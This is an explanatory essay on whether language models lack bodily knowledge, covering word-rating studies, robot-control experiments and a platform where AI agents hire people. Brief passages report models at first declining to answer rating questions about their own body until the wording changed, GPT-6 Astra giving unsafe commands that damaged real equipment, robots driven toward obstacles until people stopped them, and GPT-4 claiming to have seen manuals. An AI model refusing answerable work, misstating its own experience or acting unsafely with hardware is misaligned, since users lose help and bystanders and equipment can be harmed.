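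When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answer about instruction manuals, it began with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. The phrase may only be a figure of speech it picked up from sighted writers, and blind people use such expressions too. But a blind person who says it knows that they haven't seen the manuals, and nothing in GPT-4's answer shows that it knew it hadn't seen any.

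## How language models rate words for sense and movement

Psychologists often measure how people connect words with their bodies by asking them for ratings. A typical question is how strongly, from 0 to 5, they experience a flower by smelling it. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare its ratings with people's across thousands of words.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, did this with about 4,442 English words and four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two published collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales that don't ask about any particular sense. The study used seven of these: how good or bad the thing is, how exciting, how much in control it makes you feel, how big, how masculine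 or feminine, how concrete and how easy to imagine. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body: the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

The models wouldn't answer the Lancaster questions at first, consistently replying that they had no biological body and so couldn't experience a word by sensing or moving. They gave numbers after the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". The reworded question is about other people, like the one Speed and her co-authors put to blind participants, so a model could answer it well without ever having smelled a flower.

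### From a flower to a score

Suppose that people's ratings for smell put "flower" first, followed by "pasta", "thunder" and "justice". A model puts "pasta" first, followed by "flower", "thunder" and "justice". Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's positions in the two lists. "Flower" and "pasta" each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A perfect match would give 1. Only the order counts, so a model that rates every word one point too high still gets a ρ of 1.

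Xu and her co-authors also treated each word's ratings as a position in space, because a single scale can't show how the scales combine. Pasta and roses both have a smell, for example, but people find pasta more like noodles than roses because of how it looks and tastes. Suppose that, on the smell and taste scales alone, "flower" is at (4, 0), "perfume" at (5, 0) and "pasta" at (3, 5). "Flower" is then 1 unit from "perfume" and √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1 units, from "pasta". The researchers calculated these distances for every pair of words, using all the scales of one kind, and measured how closely each model's pattern of distances matched each person's.

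### Where the models fell short

People don't fully agree about flowers either, so a fair test is whether a model agrees with people less than they agree with each other. For each scale, Xu and her co-authors calculated the rank correlation between the ratings of many pairs of people, and between people's ratings and each model's. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no measurable shortfall in the model's agreement with people.

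| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

A model can pass despite a shortfall, especially when the sample is small. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow scale but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement. The smaller samples should have made it easier for the models to pass on the senses and movement, so the drop in the table is probably real. The drop also remained when the researchers allowed for how concrete each word was.

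The whole patterns of distances gave a similar result. For OpenAI's models, the match with people was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, but about 0.2 lower for movement. For Google's models, the match was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

GPT-4 did surprisingly well on the scales for touch, sight and the hand or arm, where its ratings were closer to a typical person's than another person's were. An individual's ratings are noisy because people's experiences differ, and a model that has learned from many writers may land nearer the average. The result therefore needn't mean that GPT-4 understands touch better than people do.

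Xu and her co-authors offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. Writers may seldom mention how they move, since few people bother to say that they bent at the waist to smell a rose. If so, better data could fill the gap in the models' information. Alternatively, knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does, in which case no amount of text would be enough.

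### Whether learning from pictures helps

According to Xu and her co-authors, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If images help, the models trained on them should have the biggest advantage on scales related to sight. The researchers used the human ratings to measure how closely each scale was related to sight. For example, ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine correlated closely with ratings for sight (0.69), while ratings for taste had almost no correlation with them (0.01).

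GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on scales more closely connected with sight. The strength of this connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 even on touch, perhaps because a picture of a petal gives some idea of how the petal feels.

But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and the companies have published too little about their training to separate the causes. A better test compares a text model with a vision model built from it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made several such comparisons among 30 models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people could answer by imagining a sensation or a position. One asks whether frying or steaming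 fish is usually louder, and another asks whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

In four matched pairs, the vision models scored an average of only 2.3 percentage points higher than their text-only counterparts. *More Than Seeing* likewise found that pictures added only a few points on written spatial problems. The vision models in Yang and her co-authors' study had learned mostly from still pictures with captions, which seldom explain what happens when someone folds, turns or reaches for something.

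The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly answered 92% of the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88% for a group of seven graduate students. On questions about sight, no model scored above about 61%, while the students scored 85%. If missing senses were the main problem, the models should have done worst on taste and smell, since none of them could taste or smell anything.

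The questions probably explain much of this. The taste questions mostly compare familiar foods, which people write about constantly, while many of the sight questions require the reader to transform a shape. For example, if you cut the number 3 in half horizontally, which way does the opening of the bottom part face? Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it faces up, like the bottom of a sideways heart, but it faces left. A person can work this out with their eyes closed, though they may have learned how by seeing and drawing.

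All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a more recent comparison found even less benefit from vision training. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared two sizes of the text-only model Qwen3 with the vision versions, Qwen3-VL. When the models rated words, the text-only version matched people better at both sizes, by 0.70 to 0.52 and by 0.51 to 0.46. Adding vision to a model therefore doesn't guarantee more human ratings, though the two versions may differ in other ways too, so the result doesn't show that training on pictures makes the ratings worse.

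### What newer models do

Xu and her co-authors collected ratings from OpenAI's models in May and June 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. Chlapanis and his co-authors tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 751 nouns that people had already rated on 14 scales. For each scale, people marked from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The researchers estimated that ratings from two separate panels of people would correlate at about 0.87.

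Five of the scales concern the senses, and one, "self-motion", concerns movement:

| Model | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | −0.09 | 0.49 |

The gap for the senses has therefore almost closed in the large models. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that a large enough model can rate sensory content as well as people do. Pictures don't seem to be necessary, because the text-only Qwen3 reached 0.81 with 8 billion weights, up from 0.32 with 4 billion. Size may also explain some of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that Xu and her co-authors linked to pictures.

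Movement remains a weakness, but lacking a body can't be the whole explanation. Neither of Google's models, Gemma 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a body, yet a small Gemma did far better than Gemini on the self-motion scale. Because this was the only scale for movement, a model could also do badly by interpreting "self-motion" differently from the participants. Someone might rate "car" high because it moves by itself, or low because you sit still in it.

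High scores also need some caution, because psychologists publish their ratings online and a model may have seen them in training. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoided this problem by predicting human ratings with simple word vectors instead of a large language model. Memorised ratings would make a model look more human than it is, so they can't explain the shortfalls that Xu and her co-authors found, but they could explain part of the later improvement.

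### Listing what comes to mind

A rating question names the feature the model has to rate. Chlapanis and his co-authors also gave the 21 models an open task, in which the models listed four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". The researchers used another language model to sort the answers into four groups: things you sense or do ("hug"), social things ("friends"), inner states ("joy") and looser verbal associations ("sun"). They then checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words.

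The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two panels of people. Bigger models did no better than small ones, and models resembled each other more than they resembled people. To check that the two tasks were comparable, the researchers looked only at the 93 words and three kinds of content that both tasks shared. On average, models reached 78% of the human level in the rating task but only 32% in the listing task.

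Feelings were the main thing missing from the models' lists. About a third of people's answers described emotions or other inner states, compared with 14% of GPT-5.4's and 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and nearly half of these models'. The models' share of answers about sensing and moving was close to people's, although they often gave such answers for different words than people did.

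The human answers to this task came from a German study, and the models worked from English translations. The figure of 0.97 measures how well one German panel would agree with another, so a panel of English speakers might also have fallen short of it. But a second experiment gave the models the original English instructions and found almost the same gap between models and people. On its 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37 and people reached 0.92. Models did better on concrete words, such as the names of everyday objects, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.53.

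Changing the instructions made some difference. Asking models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made their answers less like people's, which isn't surprising since they had none to recall. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 but left GPT-5.4's about the same. Allowing 12 answers instead of four didn't add the feelings missing from the models' answers.

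Post-training seems to have contributed as well. When the researchers tested two small models before post-training, both resembled people more than the finished versions did. Qwen3's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.36. Neither version had a body, so lacking one can't explain the whole gap between models and people. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and accurate, and someone who wants help with the word "theory" is more likely to want a definition than a memory of being bored at school.

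The open task is therefore better evidence of what models say spontaneously than of what they know. What they say spontaneously can still matter, as in the example of the freshly mopped lobby. Failing to think of a relevant feature may also be a sign that an agent monitors itself poorly.

### This plate and that plate

The meaning of ordinary words such as "this" and "that" also depends on where the speaker's body is. Children learn to use these words at two or three. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) tested how 320 speakers of English or Chinese and five models interpreted them.

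In one question, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and a third in the middle. You are Ava, and you say, "Eat that plate of fruit." Which fruit is left afterward? If "that plate" means the one near Irie, the fruit near Ava and the fruit in the middle are left. About 82% of English speakers chose this answer, but GPT-5.1 chose it only 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 34%.

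The models often chose "all of the above" instead, which makes little sense if someone has just eaten a plate of fruit. Almost no people did so. Depending on the language and the type of question, GPT-5.1 chose it 18% to 46% of the time and Qwen3 Max 54% to 84%. Wang and her co-authors argue that a model that chooses this answer out of caution has still missed the point of the question. They conclude that the models don't genuinely understand the difference between near and far.

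The paper's own figures suggest a weaker conclusion, at least for GPT-5.1. In English, it never gave the answer that swaps near and far, while 17% to 37% of people did, depending on the question. It also did nearly as well as people when Ava said "this plate". Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 34% to 80% when the speaker's words also made clear whose plate it was, compared with about 90% for people. The models seem able to draw the contrast, but they do so unreliably when only a single word marks it. A speaker can make up for this by saying "the plate next to Irie".

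Wang and colleagues also found that Chinese speakers easily took the other person's point of view but split about evenly over which plate "that" meant. English speakers were more certain about "that" but often failed to switch viewpoint when Irie was speaking. The models answered much the same way in both languages. The two groups of speakers have the same kind of body but answered differently, so the models were missing a fact about Chinese usage that having a body wouldn't have supplied.

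### Human-like structure from text alone

Some of the evidence points the other way. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported that models trained on text had recovered part of the structure of colour as people see it. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models what a word such as "left" meant in a small grid written out as text, then tested whether they could work out related words such as "right". These models are now very old, but the results fit Chalmers's view that language carries a lot of structure.

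Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked for the same kind of structure across thousands of everyday things. Their main model, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, was trained only to predict text, with no post-training. They gave it descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and it had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it was right 89% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the vectors it had formed from the descriptions placed things where people would.

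The vectors generally agreed with human ratings on 52 scales, such as how fast various animals are. The correlation was above 0.5 on 48 of the scales, and the median was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human group. The vectors also helped predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a limit of about 68% set by human disagreement. They were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that people born blind also differ most from sighted people on colour.

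These results don't contradict the poor ratings for sense and movement, because those ratings concern people's experience of a thing rather than the thing itself. Writers often mention how fast a cheetah runs compared with other animals, but they hardly ever put a number on how strongly people experience a cheetah by hearing it. A model can therefore know a great deal about cheetahs and still be poor at guessing that number.

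### What a gap in ratings proves

A low score could mean that a model lacks the relevant information, or that it has the information but doesn't use it to give ratings like people's. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell these apart in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words for the six senses and five kinds of movement, then tested it on 1,572 other words.

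Before this training, the model's pattern of ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's, and afterwards the correlation was 0.72. For example, the model learned to rate "shouter" high for hearing and for the mouth, although nobody had given it the ratings for that word. The extra training included no information about what a shouter is, so the model must already have had enough information to work out the ratings, and had mostly lacked information about how people use the scale.

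Training on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words, to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's agreement with people on movement rose too, from 0.11 to 0.35. That fits better with the idea that text contains scattered information about movement than with the idea that only a body can provide it, though 0.35 is still too low to settle the matter. The model trained on English ratings was also trained on people's movement ratings, so its success shows that a model can learn these ratings without a body, but not that ordinary text is enough.

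Chlapanis and his co-authors found a similar mismatch inside Gemma 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler features. The smallest Gemma's ratings for the senses scored −0.09 against people's, which is no useful relationship. But the researchers found a feature in the model, apparently connected with food and taste, whose activity correlated with human sensory ratings at 0.58. They chose it from many candidates, which inflates the figure somewhat. Even so, the model contained sensory information that didn't appear in its answers.

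So a gap between a model's ratings and people's is weak evidence that the model lacks information, and weaker evidence that it would continue to lack it. The gap may not matter much in practice either. A model that rates "lily" lower for smell than people do may still tell a customer that lilies have a strong scent, and that someone who dislikes perfume might prefer tulips. The human ratings are averages of what a group of people said, not correct answers, so a model could differ from them and still have every fact it needs for the job.

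A good score doesn't prove much about ability either. Wu, Conde and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on some of Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but its word ratings barely improved. Answering questions about sensations and rating words for them seem to be largely separate skills, so researchers can't safely infer one from the other.

Questions with right answers are more informative about what a model can do. A mistake like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about the number 3 could spoil a set of assembly instructions, but it may not be permanent. When Yang and her co-authors trained GPT-4o-mini on part of their test, its score on the remaining questions rose from 58% to 79%, although it still did much worse than people on questions about shapes and bodies. A model that can write and run a program could also draw the 3, cut it in half and check which way the opening faces.

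No such check is available for most movements. People rate "cup" high for the hand because they pick cups up, and a model can learn to give the same rating from text. The rating doesn't include how hard to squeeze a paper cup full of coffee, and the people who gave it probably couldn't put that into words.

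## A language model given a robot dog

People learn how hard to squeeze a paper cup by squeezing one and easing off when the coffee rises. A model can learn this way only if somebody gives it something to squeeze with, and Steven Byrnes pointed out that people know how to do that. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried it with a robot dog.

### Two teams and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, tried to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned them to two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude.

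The teams first steered the dogs with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the dogs' cameras and lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, and write a program for steering the dogs. The hardest task was to write a program that would make a dog find the ball and bring it back with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the dog. Wrong information online led the other team to give up on the easiest of several connection methods, until the organisers gave them a hint. The team without Claude was quicker at writing a steering program and at tracking the dog's position. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball unaided.

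Before the event, Anthropic checked whether its best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. It couldn't even connect to the dog. A lack of bodily experience is a poor explanation, because the people without Claude got stuck at the same point.

### The model on its own

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reports a second phase in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. The model did the rest in each of three runs.

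| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams had completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four, plus detecting the ball | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, the same process that made the models better at other things.

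The times are impressive, but they are weak evidence about the practical gap. Connecting to a camera and plotting a position are software jobs, and the earlier model and the human teams had mostly lacked information about how this dog worked. The ball was a better test of physical skill, and Opus 4.7 failed it. It could move the dog behind the ball and line it up to knock the ball home, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there.

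### Why the ball got away

With some practice, the volunteers had managed to nudge the ball home using the handheld controller. Each nudge was one turn of a feedback loop:

1. Act: push the ball towards home.
2. Observe the error: see how far the ball has strayed from the line home.
3. Relate the error to the last command: work out whether the push was too hard, too soft or at the wrong angle.
4. Correct: choose the next push accordingly, then start again.

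Leaving out the second step can be dangerous even when the task doesn't involve chasing a ball. In the first phase, the team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog walked towards the table, and an organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

A loop can also fail when every step is present. Suppose the ball is 64 cm to the right of the line home. Let eₙ be its distance from the line after n nudges, oₙ the distance that the controller observes, and k the strength of the correction:

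eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − k × oₙ

If k is 1 and the view is up to date, one nudge puts the ball on the line. If k is 0.5, each nudge halves the error, and if k is 1.5, each nudge overshoots. The table shows the results for a current view and for one that is one nudge old. Negative numbers mean the ball is to the left. In the delayed cases, the ball was still before the first nudge, so the first view is correct.

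| Correction | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, current view | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| k = 1.5, current view | 64 | −32 | 16 | −8 | 4 | −2 |
| k = 0.5, view one nudge old | 64 | 32 | 0 | −16 | −16 | −8 |
| k = 1.5, view one nudge old | 64 | −32 | −128 | −80 | 112 | 232 |
| k = −0.5 (wrong direction), current view | 64 | 96 | 144 | 216 | 324 | 486 |

Even the controller that overshoots gets the ball to the target when its view is current, but with an old view it ends up more than three times as far off as it started. At the second nudge, for example, the ball is already 32 cm to the left, but the old view still shows it 64 cm to the right, so the controller pushes it another 96 cm left. A controller that makes smaller corrections can tolerate the delay. The controller in the last row has a perfect view but increases the error with every nudge, and will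 continue to unless it compares the error with its last command and detects that it has left and right reversed.

A real beach ball is harder because it keeps rolling between nudges. Ilie and colleagues don't say whether the model's corrections were late, too strong or badly aimed.

Ilie and colleagues do say that the human teams' programs for fetching the ball failed too. The volunteers had just moved the ball successfully by hand, but they couldn't turn what their thumbs were doing into code. Hubert Dreyfus would have expected that, since he thought that people don't exercise physical skills by following rules they could write down. But a researcher with more robotics experience then wrote a program that worked. So having a body wasn't enough, and knowing about robots presumably made the difference. The successful program is text, so its form doesn't prevent a language model from writing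 it. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely write one with more time and better supporting software.

A related test suggests that models can already build a working feedback loop. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the company Andon Labs had models write software to make a drone find a person in an office and follow them. The software had to repeatedly check where the person was in the picture and turn the drone to keep them in the centre. On the real drone, software from Claude Fable 5 followed the person more closely than a program that Andon's staff had developed with coding agents. Following is easier than fetching in one respect, because the drone only has to control its own movement, not a ball's. Fable 5 was much worse at mapping the rooms, and it mistook a wall for a doorway and confidently flew the drone at it.

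### Thinking too slowly to stand up

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the problem is speed. It estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. A model that answers without reasoning first manages one command every two and a half to five seconds. One that reasons at length often takes 15 to 60 seconds, which is too slow to stop a robot from falling.

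The researchers paused the simulated robots while a model chose its next command, so that slow responses wouldn't affect the results. The models still mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, so faster computers alone would not have been enough. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated dog balanced but couldn't make it stand up, and no model got a humanoid robot up from the floor.

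But a model doesn't have to do the fast control itself. Several models that did badly at driving the joints could write a short program that kept the dog balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. A model can also leave the fast work to a controller that developers have already trained. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) used the same kind of dog as Project Fetch. Its language model ran about once a second, above trained controllers that ran 50 times a second and joint control that ran 200 times a second. People divide the work in a similar way when they walk, without consciously directing each muscle.

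In one example of this workaround, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a program that would play a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending new positions to the joints every twentieth of a second. The model received no readings of the force on the fingers, but after each attempt it was told which keys had sounded and when, and it could look at pictures of the performance. By its 33rd attempt, the program scored 0.90 out of 1 on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", compared with 0.89 for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. An excerpt from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program also played an unfamiliar C major scale well, but it scored only 0.56 on a D major scale, which uses two black keys.

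### Losing track of which way it is facing

Some failures that looked like clumsiness came from a lack of information. Berman and colleagues also had models steer a real robot dog, with a trained controller handling the walking, to find a table marked with a blue X about 25 feet away. Older models sometimes walked the dog past the table while reporting that they were getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door, and somebody had to stop it. No model managed a full loop of the office corridors, usually because the model lost track of whether it had already turned a corner.

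In simulation, laying a depth map over the camera picture made little difference and sometimes made performance worse. A compass reading, a single number giving the dog's direction in degrees, helped every model. People can feel themselves turn, partly through the balance organs in the inner ear. The compass reading gave the models some of the same information without any sensation of turning, so it is a workaround, like a blind man's cane.

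A similarly simple aid helped models control a simulated robot arm. The researchers gave them a cursor they could move over the picture to find out what was at any point and how far away it was. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model in these tests, completed 32% of a set of kitchen tasks with the cursor, up from 6% without it.

### Newer models and real arms

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, September 2026) lists three common reasons for thinking language models can't control robots: they respond too slowly, have a poor sense of space, and don't understand physical causes well enough. Isola thinks all three limitations are "starting to melt away", though delay remains a problem. Researchers outside the AI companies have since produced a good deal of evidence on this.

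Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks, with no special training for robots and no trained controller. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, ahead of all 40 specialised controllers on the public leaderboard. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same set-up. The comparison with the controllers slightly favours Astra, because the researchers gave it written task descriptions that the controllers hadn't received.

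Astra's results varied widely between tasks. On push_T, a pushing task and the one in the set most like nudging a ball, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the best specialised controller. On building a tower, it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 79% for the best specialised controller. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It also missed an object moving past on a conveyor belt.

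The same researchers created a real version of the last row of the ball table by reversing the directions in which Astra's commands moved the arm. Astra still picked up the object in four of eight attempts. In one of them, the third step of the loop worked as it should when Astra moved the arm, saw the edge of the table in the wrist camera, noted that it had forward and back reversed, and changed course. The altered limits on its commands may have given it a hint.

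Astra did much worse when Zhang and colleagues connected it to real arms. They stopped the trials after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success.

Other groups had more success with hardware. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) let Astra write programs as well as issue commands. Its tasks included assembling parts, folding towels and throwing at a target. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of the tasks, though a task could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Throwing resembles the beach ball problem because Astra can't correct a throw once the object has left the gripper and can only adjust the next one.

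Leet and colleagues compared nine models on the same real two-armed robot. Each model had 40 actions per attempt to do tasks such as putting objects in a safe or a cap on a pen. The best models scored between 45% and 48%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but the best scores can double only about once more before reaching the 100% maximum. A weakness of the study is that GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own.

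The models usually knew what to do next and how to recover from a mistake. They failed when they ran out of actions or did something they couldn't undo, such as squeezing the curved cap of a pen so that it shot out of reach. The top scorer, Gemini 4 Argon, sometimes thought for so long with the arms held out that a motor overheated and ended the attempt.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between understanding a job and doing it. In simulation, four leading models scored 86% to 99% at following instructions such as picking up a block of a particular colour. On harder handling tasks, such as pouring, scooping and carrying a pot, they scored 39% to 47%, while specialised controllers scored 63% to 66%. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor knowledge of how to grip particular objects. *AgentRoboCritic*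 (2026), which covers 12 sets of robot tasks, also identifies grasping and alignment as the main bottlenecks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra is good at navigation but unreliable at moving an object within a robot's hand.

A low score in one of these tests is poor evidence that a model can't do something. All four models that Huang and colleagues tested scored zero at stacking simulated bowls, because they kept failing to grip the rim and ran out of steps. On the real robot, the same models stacked bowls in at least 70% of attempts.

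### Practice, speed or principle

Some models found a way around the missing sense of touch when picking up real bowls. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the robot had to pinch them by their thin sides. The only feedback from the gripper was how far it had closed, and that reading was the same whether it held the side of a bowl or nothing. A person would have felt the difference, but the weaker models often misread the number and wasted actions trying to grip a bowl they were already holding. The stronger models raised the arm a little and looked to see whether the bowl came with it.

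Speed is still a serious limit on real robots, but programs and trained controllers can take over much of the fast work. Practice is harder to replace. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, older and newer models often did about equally well on their first attempt at simple control tasks, and the newer ones pulled ahead by learning more from their failures. But most of this learning was short-lived, since removing most of the earlier record of an attempt made little difference to most models. On a long, difficult walking course, even 20 practice runs didn't produce a success. Practice also leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model starts the next session no more skilled unless somebody has kept the notes or programs it wrote.

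Specialised controllers are better than general models at precise work. Both are neural networks, but the controllers have learned from large amounts of robot movement, while general models have learned mostly from text and pictures. The controllers' advantage therefore also supports Dreyfus's view that physical skill comes from physical practice. It doesn't support the idea that each AI would need its own body to practise with, because developers can copy a trained controller to another robot of the same kind, and a language model can then use it.

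For now, language models are mediocre at supervising such a controller. When Berman and colleagues let models overrule one on familiar kitchen tasks, every model made the results worse than the controller's alone, and Mythos Preview worsened them more than some older models did because it intervened too often. But on three new tasks that the controller couldn't do at all on its own, Mythos Preview's interventions made success possible.

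## Hired people and laboratories as substitutes for senses

A model that keeps knocking over a tower of blocks could have a person stack them instead. Ma and Narayanan imagined a software agent with a cooperative person to do the few things it couldn't do online. Since February 2026, real agents have been able to hire people for similar help through a website called RentAHuman, whose home page has the line "Give your AI a body."

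Some of the jobs are errands, and others give the agent an observation. Semafor, citing WIRED, mentions a listing that paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

### From request to report

An agent that wants to know something about a distant place goes through four steps:

1. It posts a listing with the task, the place, the price and the proof it wants back.
2. People apply, and the agent picks one after checking their profiles.
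3. The worker does the job and sends the proof, such as a photograph.
4. The agent compares the proof with its request. If it approves, the platform releases the payment, which it has been holding in the meantime.

The agent can do its part through a software interface, without a person clicking anything. It receives text, pictures or video, which a multimodal model can already process, and it can search a photograph for things the worker never mentioned. The agent then has the fact it was missing, though any gap in experience remains because it still hasn't stood in the square.

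### Many sign-ups, few jobs from agents

The platform's founder claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which described the site as probably a gimmick. Within two weeks the platform was reporting 539,000 registered workers, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). By December its home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

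There was much less work for them. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected the site's public listings on 20 February, they found 303, while the home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties". A single listing could ask for hundreds of people to do the same small task on social media, and the 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places in total. The home page figure was therefore probably a count of places, and Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads may be the same kind of count. Even counting places rather than listings, there were about 45 registered workers for each one.

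Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, took a later snapshot on 31 May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) analysed the 779 listings left after removing adverts and other posts without a task. The poster was labelled as human in 676 of these, as an agent or bot in 72, and as "other" in 31.

Users or the platform assign these labels, and nobody can verify them from the public data. There are good reasons to distrust them. In the February snapshot, all 99 listings that had arrived through channels meant for software were labelled "human". In the May snapshot, half of the 72 agent listings shared one displayed name, which also appeared on 13 listings labelled "human".

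The way a job was posted isn't conclusive either, since a person can also post through a software interface. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from humans "who run or use agents". The claim about disembodied AI depends mainly on whether the software itself worked out that it needed something from the physical world. Semafor describes one apparent case, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

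Only 378 of the 779 jobs, or 48.5%, required anyone to act in the physical world. Fewer still would have told an agent anything new, because a job such as holding up a sign takes a body but shows only that somebody did it. Research fieldwork is probably the closest category to buying observations, and it accounted for 30 of the 72 agent listings and about 8% of the human ones. That might mean agents use the site differently from people, but the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the differences between the two groups as a hypothesis.

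All these figures count adverts rather than finished work. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings when YeckehZaare collected them. In February, 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no places filled. Among rival sites, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none.

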